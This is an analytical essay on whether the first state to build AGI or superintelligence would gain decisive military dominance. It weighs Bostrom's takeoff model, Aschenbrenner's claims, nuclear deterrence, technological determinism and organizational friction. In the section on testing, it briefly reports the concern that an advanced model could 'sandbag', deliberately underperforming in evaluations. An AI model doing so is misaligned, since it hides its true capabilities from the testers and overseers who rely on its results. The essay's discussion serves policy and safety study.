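# Technological determinism and the claim that AGI will bring military dominance

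## The claim that AGI will bring military dominance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Some writers on AI strategy hold that the first state to build either could overpower every rival, including nuclear powers. Critics, many from security studies, respond that this claim treats a technical capability as if it settled wars and politics. They call this technological determinism, the view that technology determines social, military or political outcomes and that human choice and institutions play little part.

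People debating this claim often treat three questions as one: whether AGI will come, whether it would give its owner a large advantage, and whether that advantage would decide political outcomes. The claim of military dominance requires a yes to all three, but someone can answer yes to the first two and no to the third.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys what experts have said and calls this position the "dominance doctrine". It contrasts it with an extinction doctrine, which holds that humans will lose control of superintelligence, and a replacement doctrine, which holds that AI will take over much human work but leave the balance of power between states roughly as it is. The dominance and extinction doctrines assume about the same pace of progress, but the dominance doctrine also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence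 can control it.

### From a small lead to a decisive one

The idea that a modest lead could turn into an overwhelming one is older than modern AI. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post by pimpale, traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than people would also be better at designing smarter machines. Each generation of machines would build the next, and humans would fall far behind, in a process Good called an "intelligence explosion".

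The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a simple mathematical form. In the model of Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, a system's intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort that goes into improving it (O, for "optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further (R, for "recalcitrance"):

dI/dt = O / R

At first human researchers supply nearly all of O. At the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and from then on each gain in I also raises O. If R is a constant k and the system supplies all the effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/k, which is exponential growth. If R falls in inverse proportion to I, growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's worked case, a system that had been doubling in capability every 18 months takes only 7.5 months for the first doubling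 after the crossover and is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months. He offers these curves as illustrations and concedes that the real shape of R near the human level is poorly understood. He concludes only that the feedback makes the rise faster than it would otherwise be.

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within weeks or months, though Bostrom uses a shorter range of hours, days or weeks. He asks whether such a rise would give the leading project a *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defines as a lead, in technology and in other respects, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

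Under that definition, anyone who writes that superintelligence "gives a decisive strategic advantage" has already asserted that the lead becomes usable power, that the power is enough to win, and that winning settles who rules. Some later definitions require more. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the advantage as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents, which rules out by definition a rival who adapts successfully. pimpale adds plausible political will, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use is no advantage. Bostrom separates ability from will, and this report follows his usage.

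### Second-strike capability

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that even a very large lead would bring military dominance. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can gain by attacking first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction.

A weaker state can deter a stronger one if some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack and the stronger state believes it would fire them, even if it has fewer aircraft, factories and warheads. This limits what the stronger state can demand. Nuclear threats are hard to believe over small stakes, where ordinary military superiority still counts for a lot. But world domination would involve demands that the weaker state disarm or accept foreign rule. The weaker state might plausibly use its weapons to resist those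 demands, so the stronger state would risk its own cities by pressing them.

Nuclear states protect their second-strike forces by spreading them across silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines. In an interview with Rodriguez, the security scholar Sam Winter-Levy explained why submarines are the hardest of these to destroy. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, submarines can stay underwater for months, and seawater is almost opaque to radar, so hunters rely mostly on sound.

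Deterrence can still fail in several ways, which pimpale lists. An attacker might kill the leaders who would order retaliation (a decapitation strike) or destroy the weapons themselves (a counterforce strike). Missile defences or shelters might limit the damage from any weapons that survive. Strategists call the extreme case a splendid first strike, which destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use any. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing towards superintelligence, argues that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

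### The argument in four steps

Put together, the claim is a chain:

1. A state gains a large lead in AI.
2. The lead becomes a working military force.
3. That force defeats the rival's forces, nuclear ones included.
4. The victory, or the threat of it, yields the political result that the state wants.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Someone who gave each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones succeeded, would give the conclusion about a 41 percent chance. So it matters which steps proponents argue for and which they assume.

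Bostrom gives the most careful defence of the claim that the leading project would be far enough ahead to dominate. He looks at six technologies over which the superpowers competed, from the fission bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and finds that the second state trailed the first by one to 60 months. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would fit inside most such gaps, so the leader would finish before anyone else had started. A slower takeoff might also give one project a decisive lead. For example, the climb from human level to strong superintelligence might take a year, with nine months to the crossover, the point at which the system itself drives most of its further improvement, and three months after it. If one project starts six months ahead, it finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. If the climb takes many years or decades, Bostrom expects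 several projects to make it at about the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate.

The claim therefore depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, and opinion on that speed has shifted since 2014. pimpale argues that current language models, which take a long time to train, suggest a takeoff over months or years at best, making a decisive gap less likely. *The Manhattan Trap* grants that if AI spread gradually through economies, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage.

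Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to bring the claim into policy circles with his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he calls it "plausible" that a lead of only months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He is much less sure that the United States will have such a lead. He expects China to be able to build power plants faster and, unless American laboratories tighten their security, to steal the key algorithms or the finished model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds the further condition that rivals do not sabotage the leading project first.

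Aschenbrenner argues that better AI would lead to better armed forces by speeding up research and production. Billions of automated scientists would complete a century of military research in less than a decade, while robot factories would produce interceptors by the million and drones by the billion. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He writes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

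If each calendar year brings ten years of progress, a lead of two or three years in AI becomes a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons. This holds only if armed forces adopt the results as fast as laboratories produce them. The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War fought with equipment that it had already built, bought and trained on. Aschenbrenner acknowledges "many frictions that could slow things down" in one sentence, then replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances. He argues that research and production will be fast, but mostly assumes that the military will adopt the results quickly.

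Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, described two ways AGI could affect military power in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), which drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. His definition of AGI is broader than the usual one, covering both human-level and superhuman ability across "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks. The first of his five problems is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that rewards whoever moves first. The second is that widespread adoption of AGI might shift the balance of power. Mitre says the history of military innovation favours states that adopt a technology well over states that reach the breakthrough first. If adoption is what counts, a head start of some months is worth much less, unless the weapon hardly needs adopting,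 as might be true of a piece of software.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper of July 2026, Jackson likewise frames the contest as one of endurance and wants resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues take superweapons seriously, but they still list reorganizing militaries to spread the use of AI among their "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no technical fix.

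The boldest part of the claim, and the part on which its proponents differ most, is that AGI would make it possible to defeat a rival's nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner argues that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, that mouse-sized drones could slip across borders and disable nuclear forces from within, and that factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He opens the passage with "it seems likely" and ends it with "It would simply be no contest", but in between he only describes what such weapons could do. He does not estimate how often they would work or what the rival would be doing in the meantime. The Gulf War cannot be used to answer these questions, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

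Hendrycks and colleagues are more guarded than Aschenbrenner and draw a distinction he does not. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. "Strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, through a "transparent ocean" that exposes submarines or a missile defence that stops retaliation. They hedge their claims about both with "could", "may" and "might", but they also compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

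Mitre's wonder weapon belongs on the lower of these two tiers. His "splendid first cyber strike" borrows the language of nuclear strategy, but it would disable the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace and leave its missiles untouched. His stated worry is the military balance in key theatres, which is far short of world domination.

OpenAI has also taken up the nuclear question, in a paper on international security that supposes AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made about a century of progress, and the last of the planned Columbia-class submarines, which are meant to carry American nuclear missiles for decades, would not yet have sailed on its first deployment. This supposition is about the pace of research and gives little indication of whether anyone could find every submarine on a given day. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*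 (2025), a research agenda on catastrophe from advanced AI, includes among its open questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like, how intelligent a system would have to be to provide one, and whether cyberattacks alone would be enough.

**The political result.** Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive military advantage from using it. He observes that the United States may have had such an advantage for some years after 1945 but did not conquer the world. Human organizations avoid great gambles, distrust irreversible acts and worry about coups by their own members, and a nuclear war of conquest would have done almost unthinkable harm. He replies that a large enough lead would reduce that harm. A state that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be far more tempted to do so. This reply depends on the third step, because the harm is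 low only if the disarming strike is close to perfect. It is also strongest for a superintelligent AI with no internal factions, whereas the military claim is about states.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects that once it is clear the United States will win, it will offer China and other adversaries a deal in which they accept limits on the technology in return for a share of its benefits and a promise of noninterference. He expects them to accept because they will know they cannot win. He gives only a few sentences to this prediction, although it concerns how a nuclear-armed government would behave at a moment of great danger.

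*The Manhattan Trap* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calling for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that democracies "may be able to" turn their lead in AI into a durable advantage, which could "optimistically" bring an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War. These statements are conditional, and military superiority is less than domination. In 1991, for example, the United States was militarily superior to Russia but could not have disarmed it. In a later essay, reported by The Decoder, Amodei favours using AI to weaken autocracies from the inside but is warier of autonomous weapons and of AI in strategic decisions, where he fears too few "fingers on the button".

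The belief can shape policy even if it is false. Mitre told the senators that what nations think AGI can do might matter as much as what it can do, since a state that expects its rival to win everything has reason to act early. RAND's own exercises, in which participants played out a US government response to the arrival of AGI, provide some evidence of this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

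## What technological determinism means and whether the claim fits it

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics*, the political theorist Langdon Winner describes a "naive" form of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops entirely under its own momentum and that it alone then shapes society to fit it. This combines a claim about how technology develops with a claim about its effects. People often conflate the two when they talk about AGI, but someone could believe that "AGI is coming whatever anyone decides" without believing that "whoever has it will rule", or the reverse. The claim of military dominance depends mostly on the claim about effects.

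Determinists also differ over how much they think technology explains. Chandler (1995) defines determinism as a single-cause theory, "a simple billiard ball model of change". On that definition, a writer who calls technology the most important of several causes is not a determinist. Peter Stillman, in an essay on Marx, uses a looser definition, with hard and soft versions. A hard determinist holds that a given set of productive forces directly causes one particular set of political and legal arrangements. A soft determinist might say only that it does so "in the last instance", which leaves room for other influences.

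### From the steam-mill to soft determinism

The modern debate goes back to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits an article by the economist Robert Heilbroner with renewing that debate among historians of technology. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, used Marx's remark to ask whether technology develops in a fixed order and how a given technology shapes the society that uses it.

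He believed that technologies develop in a fixed order. As evidence, he noted that inventors working separately often arrive at the same thing at about the same time, and that most advances are small steps. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what will be possible 25 or even 50 years ahead. He called this evidence suggestive but well short of proof. He also argued that we should expect an order because people cannot use knowledge they don't have or build what their industries cannot make. Hero of Alexandria invented a steam engine in antiquity, but it was only a toy. Many centuries later, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder, and industry could not run on steam until metalworking and toolmaking had improved enough.

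Heilbroner was more cautious about how technology shapes society. A steam-mill needs workers who come to one place at fixed hours, and managers to supervise them, so in his view it imposes a certain organization of work, but it does not determine who owns the mill. The Soviet Union had much the same technical base as the older capitalist countries, and Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. Even the organization of work has other causes. Typewriters played hardly any part in bringing women into Japanese offices, though some engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into office work.

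Societies also shape technology. Manufacturers in France and later England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system failed in both countries because it had too little support from the government or the market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner borrowed the term "soft determinism" from the philosopher William James for his view that technology and society act on each other. He wrote that nobody could say whether the age of the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", but that it would surely bring the technician and the bureaucrat.

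Applied to AGI, this kind of determinism would support a forecast that armed forces will reorganize around AI, but it gives little support to one about which state will rule. The analogy is loose, since Heilbroner expressly set aside the technology of war. But if AI did develop as he thought industrial technology had, a sudden jump would be unlikely, and the first state to reach AGI would probably have rivals close behind. That state would also have to wait for its other industries to catch up before it could use AGI. Proponents of the dominance claim can answer that Heilbroner was describing human inventors, whom an intelligence explosion would replace.

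The political scientist Bruce Bimber applied a stricter test in his essay for the volume that Smith edited. He found three different accounts called technological determinism. In the norm-based account, technology seems to control society because people have come to value efficiency and productivity above everything else and no longer ask what they are for. In the unintended-consequences account, people lose control of events because nobody can foresee all the effects of a new technology. In the logical-sequence account, the laws of nature and the current state of the world allow only one course of technical development, and society must adapt to it in one particular way.

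Bimber accepted only the logical-sequence account as determinism. If norms drive technological change, people could adopt other norms. Unforeseen effects show that the future is uncertain, but they don't show that technology determines it. By this test, much of the argument for racing to AGI looks norm-based. When officials say that their country must build AGI because China will, they are choosing to put military advantage above other aims, though they may be right to do so.

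### How competition could make technology decisive

Determinism sounds implausible if it means that machines somehow override human decisions. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a more plausible version in 2015. He observed that "technological determinism" is mostly a critic's term for dismissing other people's claims, and he argued that the perspective deserved better. His version, which he calls "military-economic adaptationism", leaves people free to choose at every point. It works roughly like this:

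1. People in different societies try out different technologies and different ways of organizing themselves around them, for all sorts of reasons.
2. Some of these combinations produce more wealth or more military power than others.
3. Societies that have the more effective combinations conquer the rest, outgrow them or frighten them into copying.
4. After enough rounds of this, the surviving societies have come to look alike in the respects that competition rewards.

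Japan in the nineteenth century is a good illustration. After American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, its leaders abolished the privileges of the samurai, introduced conscription and built a modern arms industry. They could have refused to make these changes, but European powers were taking over much of Asia, and Japan might well have lost its independence. Someone who knew which weapons worked, but very little about Japanese politics, could have predicted a good deal about Japan's army in 1900.

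Dafoe also thinks that the scale of analysis matters. A historian who studies one workshop or ministry over a few years will find plenty of accident, bargaining and preference, but across whole civilizations and centuries, competition may have removed most of their effects. So people who stress human choice and people who stress technology can both be right about the same history.

This mechanism strongly supports part of what AGI strategists believe. States in serious competition will find it hard to abstain from a technology that works, and any agreement to abstain will be under constant pressure. The mechanism gives much less support to the claim that the first state to get AGI will dominate. Competition also rewards second movers who copy well, and the fear that drives the leader to build AGI would drive its rivals to imitate it or find a way around it. Over decades, this tends to make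 rivals more alike. One state would gain permanent dominance only if it won before others could respond. A fast takeoff might allow that, but the argument would then depend on the speed of the takeoff rather than on competition in general.

*Engines of power*, a later paper by Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe, studies general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. It argues that their effects on military effectiveness are "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". This is compatible with Dafoe's 2015 argument, because a technology can push all armed forces in one direction and still take decades to do it. Whether AGI would follow the pattern of electricity is disputed, since no earlier general-purpose technology could do its own research.

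Scholars of war have mostly not used these distinctions. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) argues that military historians have generally sidestepped the concept and can fall into determinist explanations without noticing. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, the American military historian Trevor Dupuy did not think that technology by itself had decided success or failure on the battlefield. But he thought the hydrogen bomb might be the one weapon able to alter the balance of power on its own. Proponents of the dominance claim are in effect proposing that superintelligence would be another such weapon.

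### Who the critics are

Many of the people who accuse AGI strategists of determinism never use the word. It doesn't appear in the essays by Weisiger and Lindsay discussed below, although both object to inferring political outcomes from a technical capability. A reader who does use it, in a comment on the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, fears that "technological determinism and promises of AI-enabled quick wins" could lead politicians to overestimate what military AI can do. Outside the military debate, Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* applies the concept to Senator Bernie Sanders's warning that AI could wipe out the working class, and notes that Sanders never uses the term either.

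In November 2025 Perry World House, a centre for global affairs at the University of Pennsylvania, published several short papers on AGI and international politics. In one of them, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist who studies war, says he cannot judge how likely AGI is. He assumes for the sake of argument that it will exist and asks what it would do for the state that had it. He separates two ways AGI might outperform people, by making better decisions and by making them faster.

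Weisiger expects better decisions to bring fewer easy victories than people imagine, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Speed might matter more, for example by letting drone swarms overwhelm a local defence, but he expects opponents to respond to that too, and nuclear weapons and popular resistance to limit what a victory could achieve. He concludes that the first state with AGI would have real military advantages, but that their nature is uncertain and "easy to overstate", and that the gain from being first is smaller than it looks. Policymakers who agreed with him would see less reason for secrecy, racing or attacking a rival before it gets AGI. He accepts that the gap between armed forces that use AI well and those that don't will widen, and he thinks well-supplied defenders who use advanced AI would benefit too.

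He challenges the second, third and fourth steps of the chain: that the lead becomes a working force, that the force defeats the rival, and that victory brings the political result. In places he relies on a premise that proponents reject. For example, he can hardly imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike "in a world in which hiding nukes is easier than finding them", but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to end that condition.

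Nikita Lalwani, a lawyer who worked on technology and national security at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace focus on the third step. They argued in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, and later at greater length on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that AI could bring very large economic and military advantages without letting one nuclear power dominate another, as long as deterrence holds. They think it probably will, but accept that if AI did undermine deterrence, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce others. Lalwani adds that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

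Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* questions whether AGI is comparable to a nuclear-style "wonder weapon." It treats AGI as a non-kinetic innovation, closer to dual-use information technology than to the bomb. If the comparison fails, proponents of the dominance claim lose a precedent, though AGI might still have large military effects of some other kind.

The policy that Aschenbrenner draws from the claim, which he calls "AGI realism", is also open to objection. One of its precepts is that America must lead, but even a United States that succeeded at every step would not necessarily be safe, because dominant states have often provoked others into uniting against them. Officials also have some say in which technologies they treat as threats to national security, and the military potential of AI does not oblige them to treat every advance in it as one.

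### Lindsay's denial that AGI is coming

Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the argument's first premise. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. He accepts that machines will outperform people at many particular tasks, as they already do at chess and go.

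One of his reasons is that the people warning about AGI have a stake in it. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that cumulative investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and points out that defence contractors can sell more if Congress fears losing a race to China. This is a good reason to check such claims carefully, but it can't show that they are false, since sellers are sometimes right about what their products can do.

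Lindsay also accuses AGI writers of contradicting themselves. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and others, in which AI is both "a key determinant of order in the world" and a destabilizing force. He compares this with the logical rule that anything follows from a contradiction, which would explain why AGI writers can predict utopia as easily as extinction. The comparison seems too strong. A technology can upset one international order and shape the next, as nuclear weapons arguably did. And a writer who says that AI will bring either one victor or a loss of human control is offering two possibilities, not asserting both.

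Lindsay builds his case on a line from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn". He argues that judgment in war depends on goals, values and commitments that machines don't have, so AI can help with observing and acting but cannot take over the whole cycle of decision. Someone who believes AGI will bring military dominance could accept this. Commanders could supply the goals while a machine designed weapons and broke into networks, and a state might gain a great advantage from a machine that cared about nothing. The argument better supports the view that automated forces will still depend heavily on people, which affects whether a state can turn a lead in AI into a working force.

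If Lindsay is right that AGI will never arrive, the chain fails, but we still wouldn't know whether its other steps hold. It could still be true that AGI would bring military dominance if it existed. His position also doesn't fit the label "anti-determinist" well, because a hard determinist about the effects of technology could agree with him.

### Determinism or a conditional forecast

Suppose someone says that a large enough lead in AI would decide the outcome. Whether this is determinism depends on how the speaker treats everything else that could affect the outcome. Call the lead L, and let x stand for one way in which people might respond to it. The rival might find a countermeasure or fail to, the leader's armed forces might adopt the technology quickly or slowly, and its president might use the new force or hold back. A hard determinist thinks that the probability of domination, P(D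 | L, x), is close to 1 whatever x is. Someone making a forecast is talking about a weighted average over all the possible responses:

P(D | L) = Σₓ P(D | L, x) × P(x | L)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader has a 90 percent chance of dominating if the rival finds no countermeasure and a 5 percent chance if it finds one. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of finding one in time, the overall probability of domination is about 82 percent. If the rival has a 70 percent chance, it is about 31 percent. A forecaster who says 82 percent expects the rival to fail, but she is not a determinist, because she agrees that what people do would change the result.

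A critic can refute hard determinism with a single good case in which human choices turned a large technical lead into a failure. Weisiger offers Afghanistan, where the United States did not lack military capacity but still could not impose the government it wanted. Afghanistan is much weaker evidence against the forecast that AGI will bring military dominance. Resistance and limited commitment mattered against the lead the United States had then, but proponents predict a much larger lead of a different kind. To answer the forecast, the critic has to show that the responses that could block domination would still be likely, or would still work, against such a lead. This usually means arguing about particulars, such as how long it takes to hide a missile launcher or retrain an army.

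Proponents who say that a large enough lead in AGI will bring military dominance need to give the size of that lead in some independent measure, such as months, and explain why it would be enough. If "large enough" means large enough to decide the outcome, the claim is true by definition. They also need to estimate how the rival would respond. A forecaster who leaves out the rival's response is assuming that it makes no difference, so even if she doesn't believe in determinism, her conclusion is no better supported than a determinist's would be.

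Some passages of AGI strategy writing come closer to determinism than others. Lindsay quotes Aschenbrenner as writing that AGI will "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage", which, taken alone, is an unconditional claim. But elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worries that the United States will lose its lead, and most of his advice would be pointless if technology fixed the outcome. He also puts the lead at one to three years, which makes his claim a forecast that could turn out wrong. However, he says very little about what China would do during those years. A critic can fairly object that this leaves out a large part of the calculation, without calling him a determinist.

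In "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, defence officials wonder whether "a six-month AI lead is enough to render an opponent blind and defenseless". The passage describes the worries of fictional officials, so it is neither a statement of determinism nor a forecast. The scenario has two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they race, and these lead to very different futures. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that human choice counts for little, although critics such as Lindsay can still object to the extrapolations that lead up to that choice.

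The label "technological determinism" fits best in Telos' *The geopolitical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), an essay on the race between technology companies. It describes a process advancing "with the relentless logic of technological power", in which whoever reaches superintelligence first will control the scientific frontier of the century. The essay makes this prediction without qualification and does not discuss what the losers of the race might do. However, it attributes the lack of checks to the absence of binding international law, which implies that governments could restrain the process if they agreed to. The essay is therefore close to determinist about the effects of superintelligence, but not about whether it has to be built.

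The Center for a New American Security, a research organization in Washington, describes the same belief more carefully, as a concern that whoever is first "could gain a strategic and permanent advantage" (CNAS, 2025). This is not determinism, because it says only that the advantage is possible. But that also makes the claim very hard to refute, since it is true if there is any chance at all. A government deciding how much to risk in a race would need to know whether that chance is closer to 2 percent or 80 percent.

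## Organizational friction between a better AI and a working force

The odds that a lead in AI would bring dominance depend partly on the second step of the chain, turning that lead into a working military force. Scholars of military innovation have written books about the organizational friction that hinders this step, meaning the delay and loss between having a technology and using it well.

Friction alone doesn't defeat the dominance claim, because the rival faces it too. Suppose the leader reaches AGI ℓ years before its rival, then needs A₁ years to turn it into forces that are ready to fight, while the rival needs A₂ years. The leader's advantage in the field is:

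ℓ + A₂ − A₁

A country that develops a better AI a year before its rival will also field it a year earlier if both militaries need eight years to adopt it. If the leader needs eight years and the rival needs only six, the rival will field it first. Whether the leader adopts more slowly than its rival, and what the rival can do while it waits, therefore matter more than whether adoption is slow in general.

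### From the laboratory to the unit

An AI model has no military effect until somebody connects it to something, such as a missile, a ship or an enemy's network. Testers then have to find out whether the combination works. Erin Dumbacher writes in a paper for Perry World House that an advanced model might "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse in a test than it can, a problem that testers of ordinary weapons don't have. Armed forces could then field a system without knowing what it will do.

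New systems also need funding. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon under President Biden, describes how the Pentagon funded Replicator, a programme to buy several thousand cheap autonomous systems for the Pacific. It wanted to move about 0.05 percent of the defence budget, less than a billion dollars, from other uses. That took more than 40 briefings to Congress, many of them from the deputy secretary of defense. Horowitz helped drive the programme and may dwell on the obstacles, but the purchase was small and had support from the top of the department.

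Horowitz says that the plants that make advanced American missiles cannot expand their capacity quickly, even with full funding. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, adds that the Royal Air Force does not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. Horowitz suspects that armed forces are underestimating AI in this area, but he thinks budgets and bureaucracy could keep such aircraft out of service until 2040 even if the software and factories were ready sooner.

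Officers then have to work out doctrine, or how to fight with the new equipment. Cheap drones are often most useful in large salvos that wear down air defences so that a few expensive missiles can get through. Commanders who learned to send one missile that evades every defence must plan differently. Joshi doubts that anyone yet knows the right mix of cheap and expensive weapons.

Units also need people who can operate and repair what they receive. Ding and Dafoe describe how the American naval officer Bradley Fiske proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890. The United States formed one in 1898, after going to war with Spain. Britain set up a corps of electrical and mechanical engineers in 1942, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 officers and men.

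Finally, people in authority have to allow the technology to change how they work. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Captains had been used to making their own decisions at sea, and radio let superiors on land give them orders. According to a historian whom Ding and Dafoe quote, it took the First World War, several acts of Congress and executive orders from President Wilson to force the change.

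### The electricity precedent

Ding and Dafoe think delays like these are normal for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and bring their full benefits only when people redesign other things around them. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained very little. Most of the gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole plant. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

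Military uses developed about as slowly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900 and a patchy global network by 1914. Aircraft carried radios in the First World War to very little effect, and Germany did not finish equipping its air force with them until 1938. Radar, which relies on a property of radio waves that Hertz had also discovered, became important only in the Second World War.

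People at the time were bad at guessing which uses of electricity would matter. Many expected a war-winning weapon, such as a ray that would kill whole armies, and a magazine in 1911 described waves of electricity destroying everything for hundreds of miles. The important uses were in communications, fire control and factory production. Even Fiske, who held many electrical patents and understood the subject as well as anyone in the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Forecasts that superintelligence will find every submarine might be wrong in the same way, though the example also counts against confident forecasts that it won't.

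Ding and Dafoe also argue that a general-purpose technology most favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology, and they test this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian army trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. Russian forces pioneered radio jamming, against Japan in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and when war cut off its imports in 1914, its factories could not replace the missing parts. At Tannenberg that year, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. German forces could listen to Russian marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

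Because Russia was poorer than Britain, Ding and Dafoe use submarines, a narrow technology from the same period, as a control. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical communications, which suggests that general backwardness was not the main cause of the electrical gap. The control is imperfect, since Russian submarines depended on German engines, and the study rests on one technology and two countries.

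They reason that if the deep learning revolution of the early 2010s was AI's equivalent of the dynamo, the long wait could last until around the 2050s. But they note that some evidence suggests the wait for productivity gains has shortened with each new general-purpose technology, and that some AI systems can act on their own, as electricity could not. They wrote before ChatGPT, when AI that could do engineering work seemed further off.

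If this theory is right, the first state to reach AGI could not overpower its rivals within months. But the theory also implies that a country with a deep AI industry could hold a military advantage for a long time, because laggards do not catch up automatically. The delay is also much shorter for narrow inventions. The US Navy introduced what historians generally count as the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. If AGI designed one devastating weapon that existing forces could use with little retraining, the submarine might be a better precedent than electricity.

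### Money and organizational change

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argued more generally that whether a state adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the armed forces would have to reorganize. A rich state can afford a high price. Reorganization is harder, especially for an old and successful force with settled ideas about its main task. The leading power can therefore fall behind in using something its own companies invented.

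Horowitz has this worry about AI. In the ChinaTalk interview he says that American companies might make the breakthroughs while the US government adopts them slowly, and that China might "get there later, but adopt the upside faster". In the formula above, he fears that A₁ will be larger than A₂. But Ding and Dafoe disagree with him about how AI will spread. In 2018 Horowitz suggested that if commercial AI leads the way, military uses could reach many countries quickly and narrow the gap between them. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring an algorithm is a small part of adopting AI, just as buying a dynamo was a small part of electrifying an army.

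In a 2025 essay, which Vandenbroeck reproduces in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn advise Washington to treat competition with China as a marathon and to spend more on training officials, modernizing government data and buying practical systems. They write that China is aiming for widespread use of AI in particular industries by 2027. Their list of what models cannot do describes the systems of 2025 and is now out of date, but their argument about adoption doesn't depend on it, because a state can be slow to use even a very good model.

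The essay supports this claim with figures from business. By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results, and industry surveys report that 88 percent of pilots never reach production. These figures are weak evidence about armed forces. The essay does not explain how failures were counted, and a company that tries ten cheap pilots and keeps one may be adopting AI sensibly.

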